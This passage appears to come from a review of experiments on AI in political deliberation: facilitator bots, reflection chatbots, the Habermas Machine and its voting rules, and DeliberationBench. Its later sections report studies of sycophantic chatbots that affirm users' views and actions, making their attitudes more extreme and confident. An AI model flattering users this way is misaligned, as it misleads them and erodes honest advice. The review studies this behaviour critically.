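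That seems too little to explain the whole improvement in decisions, especially since private messages worked just as well. Some of it may be explained by the fact that Córdova and colleagues counted a group as successful only if its members were unanimous. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent about 60 percent more messages expressing agreement. Some groups without AI may have had two members who found the right answer and one who didn't. Helping such a group finish its discussion is useful, but in politics the same push could produce agreement when there is no right answer.

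The two tasks also differed in difficulty. In the hiring task, each member's initial facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to share information. In the city task, everyone initially favored the same wrong option. The facilitator did not improve the decision in the city task, which is more like a political discussion among people who already agree, such as the groups in the Colorado experiment. Because the model, group size and facilitation strategy also differed, nobody can yet say how much of the difference in results comes from the task.

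GPT-4o interrupted the city discussions every 90 seconds, whether or not the group needed help. Better timing could make a facilitator less distracting. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a facilitator trained to judge when to speak. It sent a quarter fewer messages and used 29 percent fewer words than one designed by experts. Groups rated their discussions about equally productive with either facilitator, at 4.07 and 4.09 out of 5.

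### Reflection before the discussion

An AI can also help people before they meet and then stay out of the conversation. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition.

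Participants read a short neutral briefing and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some chatted with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Its questions prompted them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. It was instructed not to push them toward any position. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text without any AI.

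Groups whose members had reflected with AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index than groups that had watched a video, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. A difference of 0.31 means that about 62 percent of the AI groups scored above the median video group. Reflecting alone brought no detectable improvement over the video. AI reflection mostly helped groups whose members disagreed about the policy, which scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than comparable video groups. In groups without opposing views, all three activities led to similar scores.

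The comparison with solitary writing separates the effect of the AI's questions from the effect of having time to think. Solitary writing made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did. This fits Kunda's work on the effect of having to justify oneself, and suggests that a chatbot's follow-up questions can create some of that pressure to justify. A human interviewer might do as well or better, but no group had one.

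Gemma 4 also scored the transcripts. If the chats taught people to write in a style that the model rates highly, their scores would rise even if their reasoning didn't improve. Li and colleagues checked the scores against those of another model and against human judgments of 108 messages, and found them reliable. That check rules out careless scoring, but it could miss a small bias in favor of one condition. The quality gain came from slight improvements on several parts of the index, none of them clearly significant by itself in the comparison with the video.

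The AI showed little sign of steering people's opinions. During the activity, 30 percent of the people who talked to the AI changed their answer about the policy, compared with 23 percent of those who wrote alone and 17 percent of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved in the same direction by about the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The AI seems to have made some people reconsider earlier than they otherwise would have. The distance between the most extreme members of each group also shrank during discussion, by 0.56 points after AI reflection and 0.37 after the video, so opinions within groups may have converged slightly more after AI reflection.

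Before the discussion, people who had talked to the AI reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than people in the other two conditions. Afterward, they were no longer clearly ahead of the video group, apparently because talking to actual opponents gave the others much of the same benefit.

### Adding viewpoints that nobody has raised

Even a group that argues well can overlook an important consideration because nobody present has reason to think of it. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) built ArgumentBot to fill such gaps. They asked 66 European experts about the use of AI in health care and compiled their arguments into a list. Groups of four or five British participants then discussed the topic for ten minutes. After 2, 5 and 8 minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list and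 chose a missing argument at random. The bot presented it in a message beginning "Have you considered".

In two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, participants in groups with the bot mentioned more distinct arguments. In the first, the average was 16.2 per group, compared with 14.7 without the bot. In the second, it ranged from 16.2 to 17.4 depending on how the researchers labeled the bot, compared with 15.4 without it. The effect was most consistent when the label was "moderator", and telling people that the moderator was an AI made no significant difference.

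These counts exclude the bot's own messages but include any of its arguments that participants took up. Since the bot supplied three arguments and the groups gained at most two, it may not have prompted any ideas beyond its own. It could also make different groups' discussions more alike, because it draws on the same list every time. Participation did not become more balanced, and in the second experiment people felt they had less opportunity to contribute. Under three of the four labels, they also rated the discussion as less representative of different views, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments often interrupted the exchange and its list of expert opinions left out fringe views.

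Other designs give the missing argument to a fictional person. Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, used a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people to create typical citizens with different opinions. Their "deliberative AI" picked one whose opinions were missing from the conversation and argued from that person's perspective, using evidence from a set of documents. A "supportive AI" summarized the discussion and looked for common ground. Four groups of students discussed offshore wind farms and energy standards for homes, one topic with each AI.

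With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, while most became more moderate with the deliberative AI. This fits Sunstein's account of group polarization, because a summary repeats the group's one-sided arguments while a new perspective balances them. But the experiment had only 16 participants, and two groups out of four could easily polarize by chance. Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive. Sunstein's explanation is a good hypothesis for a larger experiment, which should include groups without AI.

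In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried a similar tool in a student assembly on campus sustainability. The 19 members were volunteers, and most already cared about the topic. After half an hour of discussion in small groups, human facilitators used the tool to generate characters representing absent people who might be affected, such as the owner of a small local business. The students read these characters' objections and discussed whether to take them into account. Some groups then added questions about small businesses to their list for an expert panel.

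The students found the tool useful for starting discussion, though some of its suggested questions were too general. One warned that it could become a poor substitute for inviting people with different backgrounds. That risk is serious because language models tend to be worst at predicting the opinions of minority groups, the people most likely to be absent. The students also reported more empathy for those who disagreed with them, but they had been in other discussions that day and there was no control group. Although humans ran the session, the model's output determined which missing perspectives were treated as important, and so had some influence over what the experts had to answer.

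### Different uses improved different outcomes

The table compares the larger experiments. It leaves out the Dutch and student-assembly studies, which are too small to show which outcomes improved.

| What the AI did | Experiment | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarized, or responded to problems in the conversation | Parisi and colleagues | Preference for the discussion format | Consensus, equality of participation, feeling heard |
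| Called on members and kept track of the facts | Alsobay and colleagues | Number of facts shared, groups in which everyone contributed facts | Quality of decisions |
| Summarized, nudged quiet members and challenged early agreement | Córdova and colleagues | Unanimous correct decisions, private facts shared (if it wrote to the whole group) | Equality of participation |
| Asked questions before the discussion | Li and colleagues | DQI, mainly in groups that disagreed | Understanding of opponents after the discussion, compared with the video group |
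| Added missing arguments | Vuk and colleagues | Number of distinct arguments | Equality of participation, feeling represented |

Three of the four experiments that measured equality of participation found that the facilitator had no effect on it. The exception is the city task, where Alsobay and colleagues measured whether everyone contributed at least one fact. GPT-4o helped more groups meet that minimum but didn't reduce how much the most active person contributed. Text chat may hide some of what a facilitator could achieve. Several people can type at once, so a talkative member doesn't prevent others from contributing as she would in a spoken discussion, and a facilitator has less need to hold her back.

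The experiments still lack the most important comparisons for Deliberative Polls. Only Alsobay and colleagues included human facilitators, who were untrained and worked on a task without political content. None of the experiments tested people's factual knowledge of a policy before and after the discussion, or measured whether the gap between parties narrowed. Li and colleagues found that a language model can raise the quality of a short discussion, but it could do so without producing the gains in knowledge that make a Deliberative Poll worth holding.

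## Experiments with AI-written common-ground statements

The facilitators in these experiments added messages to a discussion among participants. An AI mediator replaces that discussion and works from what each person writes to it privately. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiments, which tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

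### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups of about five people considered three questions in an hour, such as whether to privatize the National Health Service. For each question, members had five minutes to write their opinion and reasons, averaging 65 words. A language model with 70 billion parameters used these responses to draft 16 candidate statements. A smaller model then predicted how each member would rank them.

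The smaller model gives every statement a score for each person, based on the question and what that person wrote. Tessler and colleagues trained it on the rankings of earlier participants, using a standard formula that connects scores with choices:

probability that a person prefers X to Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of Y − score of X))

If X scores one point more than Y, the predicted probability that the person prefers X to Y is 73 percent. Sorting a person's 16 scores gives her predicted ranking, and a simulated election using these rankings as votes picks one winner.

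The machine repeats the process to get several winning statements (normally four, according to *habermas machine*, an explainer based on the paper and its supplementary materials). The members then rank these statements themselves, and their rankings decide the winner. Each member writes a private critique of it. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the winning statement, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

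In their 2026 discussion of the machine, Tessler and colleagues credit the simulated election, more than the drafting, with producing statements that people endorsed. Predicting the rankings for that election took a specially trained model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024, predicted them less accurately when given only instructions, though current models might do better.

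### How the votes are counted

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze sets out in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018). Suppose nine people rank three statements. Four rank them A > B > C, three B > C > A, and two C > A > B. A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The majorities form a cycle, as they did with coal, gas and wind.

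The Schulze method resolves the circle by also counting indirect wins. B loses to A directly, but B beats C and C beats A, which makes a path from B to A. A path is as strong as its weakest win, so this one has a strength of 5, the smaller of 7 and 5. For each pair of statements, the one with the stronger path to the other wins.

| Pair | Strongest path for the first statement | Strongest path for the second statement | Winner |
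|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B: 6 | B→C→A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A→B→C: 6 | C→A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B→C: 7 | C→A→B: 5 | B |

A wins both its comparisons and becomes the group statement, although five of the nine people prefer C to A.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because it keeps near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. If the machine drafted two versions of A and each person voted only for her favorite, the four votes for A might split two and two, and B would win with three. Under the Schulze method, both versions would still beat B by 6 to 3, and one of them would win. This protection is useful because a language model that writes 16 statements from the same five paragraphs is likely to repeat itself.

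### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators, who were not professionals, received instructions on how to write a good group statement and a bonus each time the group liked theirs best. In every round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time.

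The machine's statements had a modest lead over those written by amateurs. They were longer, averaging 126 words to the amateurs' 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

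An exploratory analysis suggests that opinions converged just as much when the human mediator wrote the better statement. If so, the convergence results from the procedure of private mediation, and the machine's main advantage is that it takes seconds rather than the several minutes a person needs. The comparison left out the critique round, so it can't show whether a human mediator would have used people's objections better or worse than the machine.

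The critiques improved the machine's statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To test whether this was merely because members had put effort into the revision, the researchers had 245 other people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher, so the content of the critiques mattered.

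### Groups became less divided

Before and after the session, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on each question. Tessler and colleagues measured division with a simple index:

group agreement = |percentage who agree − percentage who disagree|

A group of five scores 20 on the agreement index if it splits three to two, and 60 if it splits four to one. The index rose by 9, 9 and 6 points in the three main sets of groups. A rise of 8 points is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion, since each such switch raises a group's score by 40 points. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent.

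Participants said their view had stayed the same in 60 percent of rounds and had moved closer to the group in 30 percent. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought. Some of them probably chose it only because they found it better written.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and agreement within their groups did not change. This suggests that reading what others think is not enough to increase agreement, much as information without discussion did little in New Haven and Tanzania. But the researchers recruited these people separately instead of randomly assigning everyone to a condition. These participants also wrote no critiques, so the difference could come from the group statement, the extra thinking that critiques require, or both.

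The index ignores how strongly people hold a view, so a group that moves from mild to strong agreement gets the same score both times. It doesn't measure how much the spread of opinions fell, so the results are hard to compare with those from Deliberative Polls, where the spread within groups hardly changed. Some additional convergence would not be surprising, since the Habermas Machine gives groups the kind of joint task that Deliberative Polls avoid.

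### Movement toward the majority

About three quarters of the discussions began with some disagreement. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 percent of them and the minority side in 20 to 26 percent. Participants' ratings also moved toward the majority's position on average. Sunstein calls this pattern group polarization, and Deliberative Polls did not show it on average. Participants in these experiments did not face the rest of their group, which should have reduced social pressure, but they could still infer from a group statement roughly where the others stood.

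To find out whether the machine favored the majority, Tessler and colleagues used a text embedding, which represents the meaning of a passage as a long list of numbers. They drew a line between the embeddings of "agree" and "disagree" answers to each question and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated how much weight each person's opinion needed to reproduce the group statement's position. In a simplified case with the minority's opinions at 0 and the majority's at 10, a statement at 7.1 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, and one at 6.4 gives it 0.36.

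Those were the actual average weights before and after the critiques. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, so the initial statements represented them in proportion to their numbers. The revised statements gave them somewhat more weight, probably because people who disliked the first statement had more to object to. The researchers also found that groups whose statements leaned more toward the majority did not move significantly further toward the majority's position.

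The weights show where a statement stands between yes and no, but not whether it contains the minority's reasons. A vague compromise could come out at 6.4 without mentioning any of them. The measure is also noisy. A person's position on the line accounts for only 41 percent of the variation in how strongly they agreed, so a real connection between the slant of the statements and people's changes of opinion would be easy to miss.

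### Giving minorities a guarantee

An average weight also can't protect a minority in any particular group. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze method lets a slim majority override everyone else. Suppose five of nine people rank three statements A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. The method picks A because five people prefer it to each alternative, even though the other four like it least.

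They propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin devised in the early 1980s. A coalition can block a statement if

coalition's share of the voters + share of the statements that all its members prefer > 100%

The four people who rank A last are 44 percent of the voters, and the two statements they prefer to it are 67 percent of the statements. Those shares add up to 111 percent, which is more than 100, so the four can block A. The five who prefer A to B are 56 percent of the voters, but A is only 33 percent of the statements. Those shares add up to 89 percent, so the five can't block B. C is blocked because all nine people prefer B to it. That leaves B, which everyone ranks first or second.

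Clone independence, the reason for choosing the Schulze method, looks less attractive from this point of view. Chooi and colleagues imagine a machine that drafts 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, because the 99 neutral statements count as one. With the veto core, even a small minority could block the insulting statement, because they prefer nearly all the others.

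In simulations, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method can pick statements that fall well short of this standard. ChatGPT generated both the statements and the voters' preferences, so the results don't show how often the method would fail with real groups. The veto core gives coalitions power according to the share of statements they prefer, which makes it vulnerable to a biased model that produces a biased set of statements. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants would first have to find the source of the statements acceptable.

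### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online research platform. To test the machine on a more representative group, Tessler and colleagues had the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies, select 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Group agreement rose as it had in the earlier experiments. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the questions.

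| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum. Opinions on Brexit didn't change, and a shift against free childcare from birth was not statistically significant.

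These shifts could be what people conclude when they consider an issue more carefully. People in Manchester also moved away from prison. But the AI statements could also have steered people toward these views. Tessler and colleagues tested for this by checking whether groups moved further toward a position when more of the AI statements they received leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. However, comparing groups could miss a slant that was present in every group's statements. A uniformly left-wing slant would fit four of the five shifts but not the one on national pride. A control group that wrote opinions and critiques without receiving any AI statements would have been a better test.

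In one session described in the explainer, five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The machine's winning statement was mainly against it and suggested that the government find ways to raise turnout without coercion, which none of the five had proposed. By the end, four of them opposed fining people who don't vote, and one still disagreed. Good human mediators also invent compromises, and this one may have been what the group needed, but it made an idea from the machine part of the group's official position.

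### Benefits that nobody measured

The experiments measured endorsement, the quality of the statements and changes of opinion. They didn't test factual knowledge, the outcome on which Deliberative Polls have their most consistent results. In a survey after the sessions, participants often reported that they had learned about the issue and about other viewpoints, but no test confirmed this. Even the virtual assembly had no experts or fact-finding, so participants could learn mostly from each other's paragraphs, through the machine. The machine doesn't check facts, so if five people share a false belief about asylum law, its statement may repeat it.

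The researchers asked for people's final positions at the end of the session, so it is unknown whether the changes lasted a week. Most changes of policy opinion after the weekend in Dallas had faded within ten months, and changes from an hour of writing seem unlikely to last longer. The experiments also didn't measure the gap between parties or feelings toward political opponents.

No decision depended on the statements, so participants had little reason to be insincere. In a real decision, someone who mildly dislikes a tax might write that she could never accept it, hoping the machine will move the statement toward her view. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 discussion that people might learn to do this with practice and that the effects are hard to predict.

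### From five people to a thousand

The machine has mediated only very small groups, but its promise is mostly for large ones. The 2026 discussion proposes splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a common-ground statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at every level, which is much easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

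This arrangement could leave out the views of a minority spread evenly across tables. If two people at every table share an objection and each table's statement omits it, the objection of 200 people never reaches the next level. Proportional weighting at each table would help, but only if it worked at nearly every table.

Some evidence suggests that summaries of large groups represent minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave language models 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants marked whether they considered their own view a minority one, and every model represented the opinions marked this way less well than the rest. The models only summarized the opinions, without a simulated election or critiques, so the result doesn't contradict the proportional weights that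 Tessler and colleagues found in small groups, but those weights may not carry over to large ones.

### Agreement on a text and mutual understanding

Political theorists have raised more basic objections to the machine. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the process isn't deliberation at all. Participants write twice and evaluate twice, always alone. They never defend a view to someone who rejects it. When they change their minds, they are responding to a text that an algorithm selected because they are likely to accept it, rather than to another citizen's argument.

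He also thinks the machine's name rests on a misreading of Habermas. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but a discussion can be worthwhile without reaching it. The machine is designed to produce agreement, so irreconcilable positions count as a failure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe, who sees a possible conflict between optimizing for consensus and letting people reason freely with each other.

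Tessler and colleagues reply in the 2026 discussion that "common ground" can mean less than consensus. It covers whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation. A statement might record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. The statements are proposals, which people can criticize and reject before anyone makes a decision.

This answers, at least in principle, the charge that the machine must hide disagreement. But the version tested learned to write statements that people would endorse, and the experiments didn't test whether members could explain the other side's reasons afterward. Researchers could test this by asking each member to summarize an opponent's view and having the opponent grade the summary. The Deliberative Reason Index would also help distinguish a group that understands its disagreement from one whose members have merely approved the same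 statement.

Palomo Hernández is less convincing when he calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian. He bases this on a 2022 predecessor that added up everyone's predicted agreement. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which counts only rankings, so a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. Its bias toward majorities, which Chooi and colleagues identify, is the more serious problem.

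### People who never meet

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethics researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine citizens making policy through the machine from separate pods. He argues that much of the work of democracy happens through friction between people, because an opponent's anger or hurt reveals what she values. He notes that Tessler and colleagues did not measure respect, trust or empathy. He also worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

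The 2026 discussion concedes that digital mediation may do little to build trust and empathy, and that a policy may be harder to carry out if the people who agreed to it don't trust each other. But people may be more honest when nobody is watching. The discussion also argues that a face-to-face meeting benefits the few who attend, while the policy may affect millions, so a system that includes more of them could be worth some loss of contact.

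How much the loss of personal contact matters depends on the purpose. A school board that needs wording most parents can accept may not need them to become friends. The loss matters more if the aim is to reduce hostility between parties, since personal contact may have warmed people's feelings in Dallas. Adding the "thermometer" questions to the next experiment would be easy and would show whether written mediation also warms people's feelings.

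### Democracy as a technical problem

In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) criticize technosolutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems, in this case that cheaper and faster software can fix democracy. They argue that it treats citizens as separate individuals, bypasses the parties, unions and movements through which people without much money gain power, and gives large technology companies a role in the process. One of their examples is a European citizens' panel on virtual worlds, which gave participants virtual-reality goggles for an online session. They report that the virtual world added nothing and that participants held nearly all of the session on ordinary video calls.

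Much of this applies equally to mini-publics with human moderators, as Oleart and Palomo Hernández intend. It therefore gives more reason to doubt what any sample of citizens can achieve without organized groups behind it than to prefer a human mediator to an AI one. Tessler and colleagues suggest using the machine within a larger process and don't propose that it replace parties or elections. They think some of its most practical uses may be in places such as neighborhood associations and universities.

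The point about ownership is harder to answer. Someone has to choose the training data, the voting rule and the questions, and in these experiments DeepMind's researchers chose all three. They generated the questions with a language model and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. The 2026 discussion leaves open who should train and run such a system. Palomo Hernández noted in 2025 that only the design team had tested the machine. The favorable results therefore come from its developers, just as most results on Deliberative Polls come from the developers of that method. However, the questions and the participants' responses are public, so outside researchers could use them to check the minority weights or rerun the elections under a different voting rule.

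## Experiments with chatbots as discussion partners

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments responded to each other's opinions, though they never met. Someone who discusses policy with an AI advisor has no other citizens to respond to. Such discussions are the easiest use of AI to offer to millions of people, and the least like a Deliberative Poll.

### Proposals from four Deliberative Polls

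Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx built *DeliberationBench* to find out whether chatbots change people's opinions in the same direction as Deliberative Polls. They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including America in One Room and the climate poll on Stanford's platform. Twenty-nine of the proposals concern American politics, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and the rest concern how chatbots should behave. The researchers left out immigration and other issues where the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

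The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the rest, the control group, talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, which lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers gave the chatbots no position to argue for. In the policy conversations, their only instruction to the model was not to reveal its name or maker.

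About 44 percent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average person's answers moved by 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. In the 21 Deliberative Polls that Luskin and colleagues analyzed, the average answer moved by about 2 points on the same scale but on different questions. Some of the movement in both cases is random variation.

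For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after chatbot conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after a conversation with a chatbot. The association was significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), and it also held within political parties. In the control group, it was not significant for either (p = 0.46 and 0.26). The control group matters most for the questions about chatbots, because any conversation with a chatbot might affect people's opinions about chatbots. However, it was only a third as large as the group that discussed policy, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect.

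### What a correlation of averages can show

The correlation is evidence that the chatbots' influence was not arbitrary. A model that pushed people in directions unrelated to those of a Deliberative Poll would have failed this test. But a correlation ignores how large the changes are and where zero lies. Consider a poll and two imaginary chatbots:

| Average change in support | Deliberative Poll | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
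|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | +0.4 | +0.04 | −0.6 |
| New nuclear plants | +1.0 | +0.10 | 0.0 |
| Election day as a holiday | +1.6 | +0.16 | +0.6 |

Both chatbots' effects on opinion have a correlation of 1 with the poll's effects. But chatbot X moves people only a tenth as far as the poll did, and chatbot Y lowers support for the wealth tax, while the poll increased support.

Averages also don't show whose ratings changed, so a chatbot could match a Deliberative Poll on every average while leaving the two sides further apart. Suppose five people rate a proposal at 3 and five rate it at 7. If a Deliberative Poll moves only the opponents, to 5, and a chatbot moves only the supporters, to 9, the average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases. But the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1 in the poll and rises from 2 to 3 with the chatbot.

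The correlation also doesn't explain why people changed their minds. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that a chatbot could move users in the "right" direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They would treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning, but they don't want developers to train models to reach a perfect one. They also have to assume that another random sample would have changed its mind in roughly the same way as the one that deliberated. Whether the polls should be the standard is a separate question.

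The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the 12 tests. But with about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, the experiment could have missed modest differences. Users' opinions of the models varied more. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 much lower on most of these qualities. As with the facilitators in the charity experiment, how much people liked an AI was a poor indicator of its effects.

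### Opinions did not converge

The chatbots' effects differed from those of the polls when Hewitt and colleagues looked beyond the averages.

| Change | Deliberative Polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, political questions | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Spread, questions about chatbots | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Partisan gap, all questions | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The spread of people's answers was significantly larger after the conversation than before it (p < 0.01). The better test compares this change with the change in the control group, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.07), so the evidence that chatbots made opinions more varied is weak.

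The evidence that the partisan gap failed to shrink is stronger. A change of 0.03 with a p-value of 0.71 implies a margin of error just under 0.2 points, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a narrowing as large as the polls' 0.31. But ten minutes with a chatbot should narrow the gap less than a weekend of discussion, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect half as large as the polls'. The shorter conversation explains the spread less well, because the spread moved in the opposite direction.

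### Sycophancy as an explanation

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the cause, though they did not test this. A sycophantic chatbot would give supporters of a wealth tax mostly reasons for it and opponents mostly reasons against it, and both would become more convinced. In a Deliberative Poll, another member of the group would probably object. Chatbots do seem to agree with people more than other people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, although the actions concerned personal conduct rather than policy.

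Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, varied how agreeable a chatbot was in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, some with a version instructed to question them, and some with the ordinary model. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. Across the experiments, the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the opposite. In the third experiment, which separated flattery from information, one-sided facts caused most of the effect on attitudes, while flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

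A sufficiently sycophantic chatbot can push people's views further apart. But the chatbots in *DeliberationBench* were not instructed to agree with anyone, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of ordinary models on attitudes.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment gives a further reason for doubt. They had 1,510 Americans make decisions in 10 of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the user's initial leaning. Even so, the decisions of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. When the researchers told the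 chatbot to be more sycophantic, this convergence weakened, but decisions still ended up no further apart than those of people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom predicted that AI advice would drive people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the other 38 percent. This may hold less well in politics. Only one of the 30 tasks asked people to rate a public policy, and party loyalty gives people a reason to ignore opposing political arguments, whereas they have no such reason when estimating a tax bill.

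### Chatbots that agree or disagree about politics

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and write down their position. Each person then had a short conversation with GPT-4.1, which spoke as a supporter of either their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with their position.

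Whether the chatbot agreed made no detectable difference to people's own positions. This is only moderate evidence against sycophancy as an explanation. Participants were rating a summary of a statement they had just written, so most probably already agreed with it strongly and had little room to become more extreme. They had plenty of room to become less extreme, but a disagreeing chatbot didn't have that effect either. The study also had no group without a political chatbot, so it can't show whether all four versions moved people by the same amount.

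The conversations did affect how people felt about the parties. Kim and colleagues compared each group with people whose chatbot shared their party and opinion. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with them raised warmth toward that party by 4.3 points. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed lowered warmth toward their own party by 2.3 points. Both changes narrow the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, the usual measure of hostile partisanship, but only the first resembles the change in Dallas, where each side's rating of the other rose by about 15 points. When the researchers asked again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. A chatbot that represents the other party may therefore be a weak and brief substitute for meeting its members. People were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and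 their opinion.

A much smaller experiment found that disagreement did change minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students talk to a version of GPT-3.5, now an old model, about whether economic growth helps the environment. Fifty-nine percent changed their stance after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed, compared with 31 percent for one that gave both sides and 33 percent for one that always agreed. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and it would not have been if one fewer student had changed their stance after talking to the disagreeing chatbot. The measure also counted any switch between agreeing, disagreeing and being unsure, so it doesn't show whether people's views became more extreme.

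Sycophancy is a possible but poorly supported explanation for the *DeliberationBench* result. A simpler possibility is that participants in a Deliberative Poll share a briefing booklet, a panel of experts and a group, while chatbot users each have a different conversation. One person might ask how much a wealth tax would raise, and another might ask whether the rich would emigrate. Their opinions could diverge even if the chatbot answered both questions fairly.

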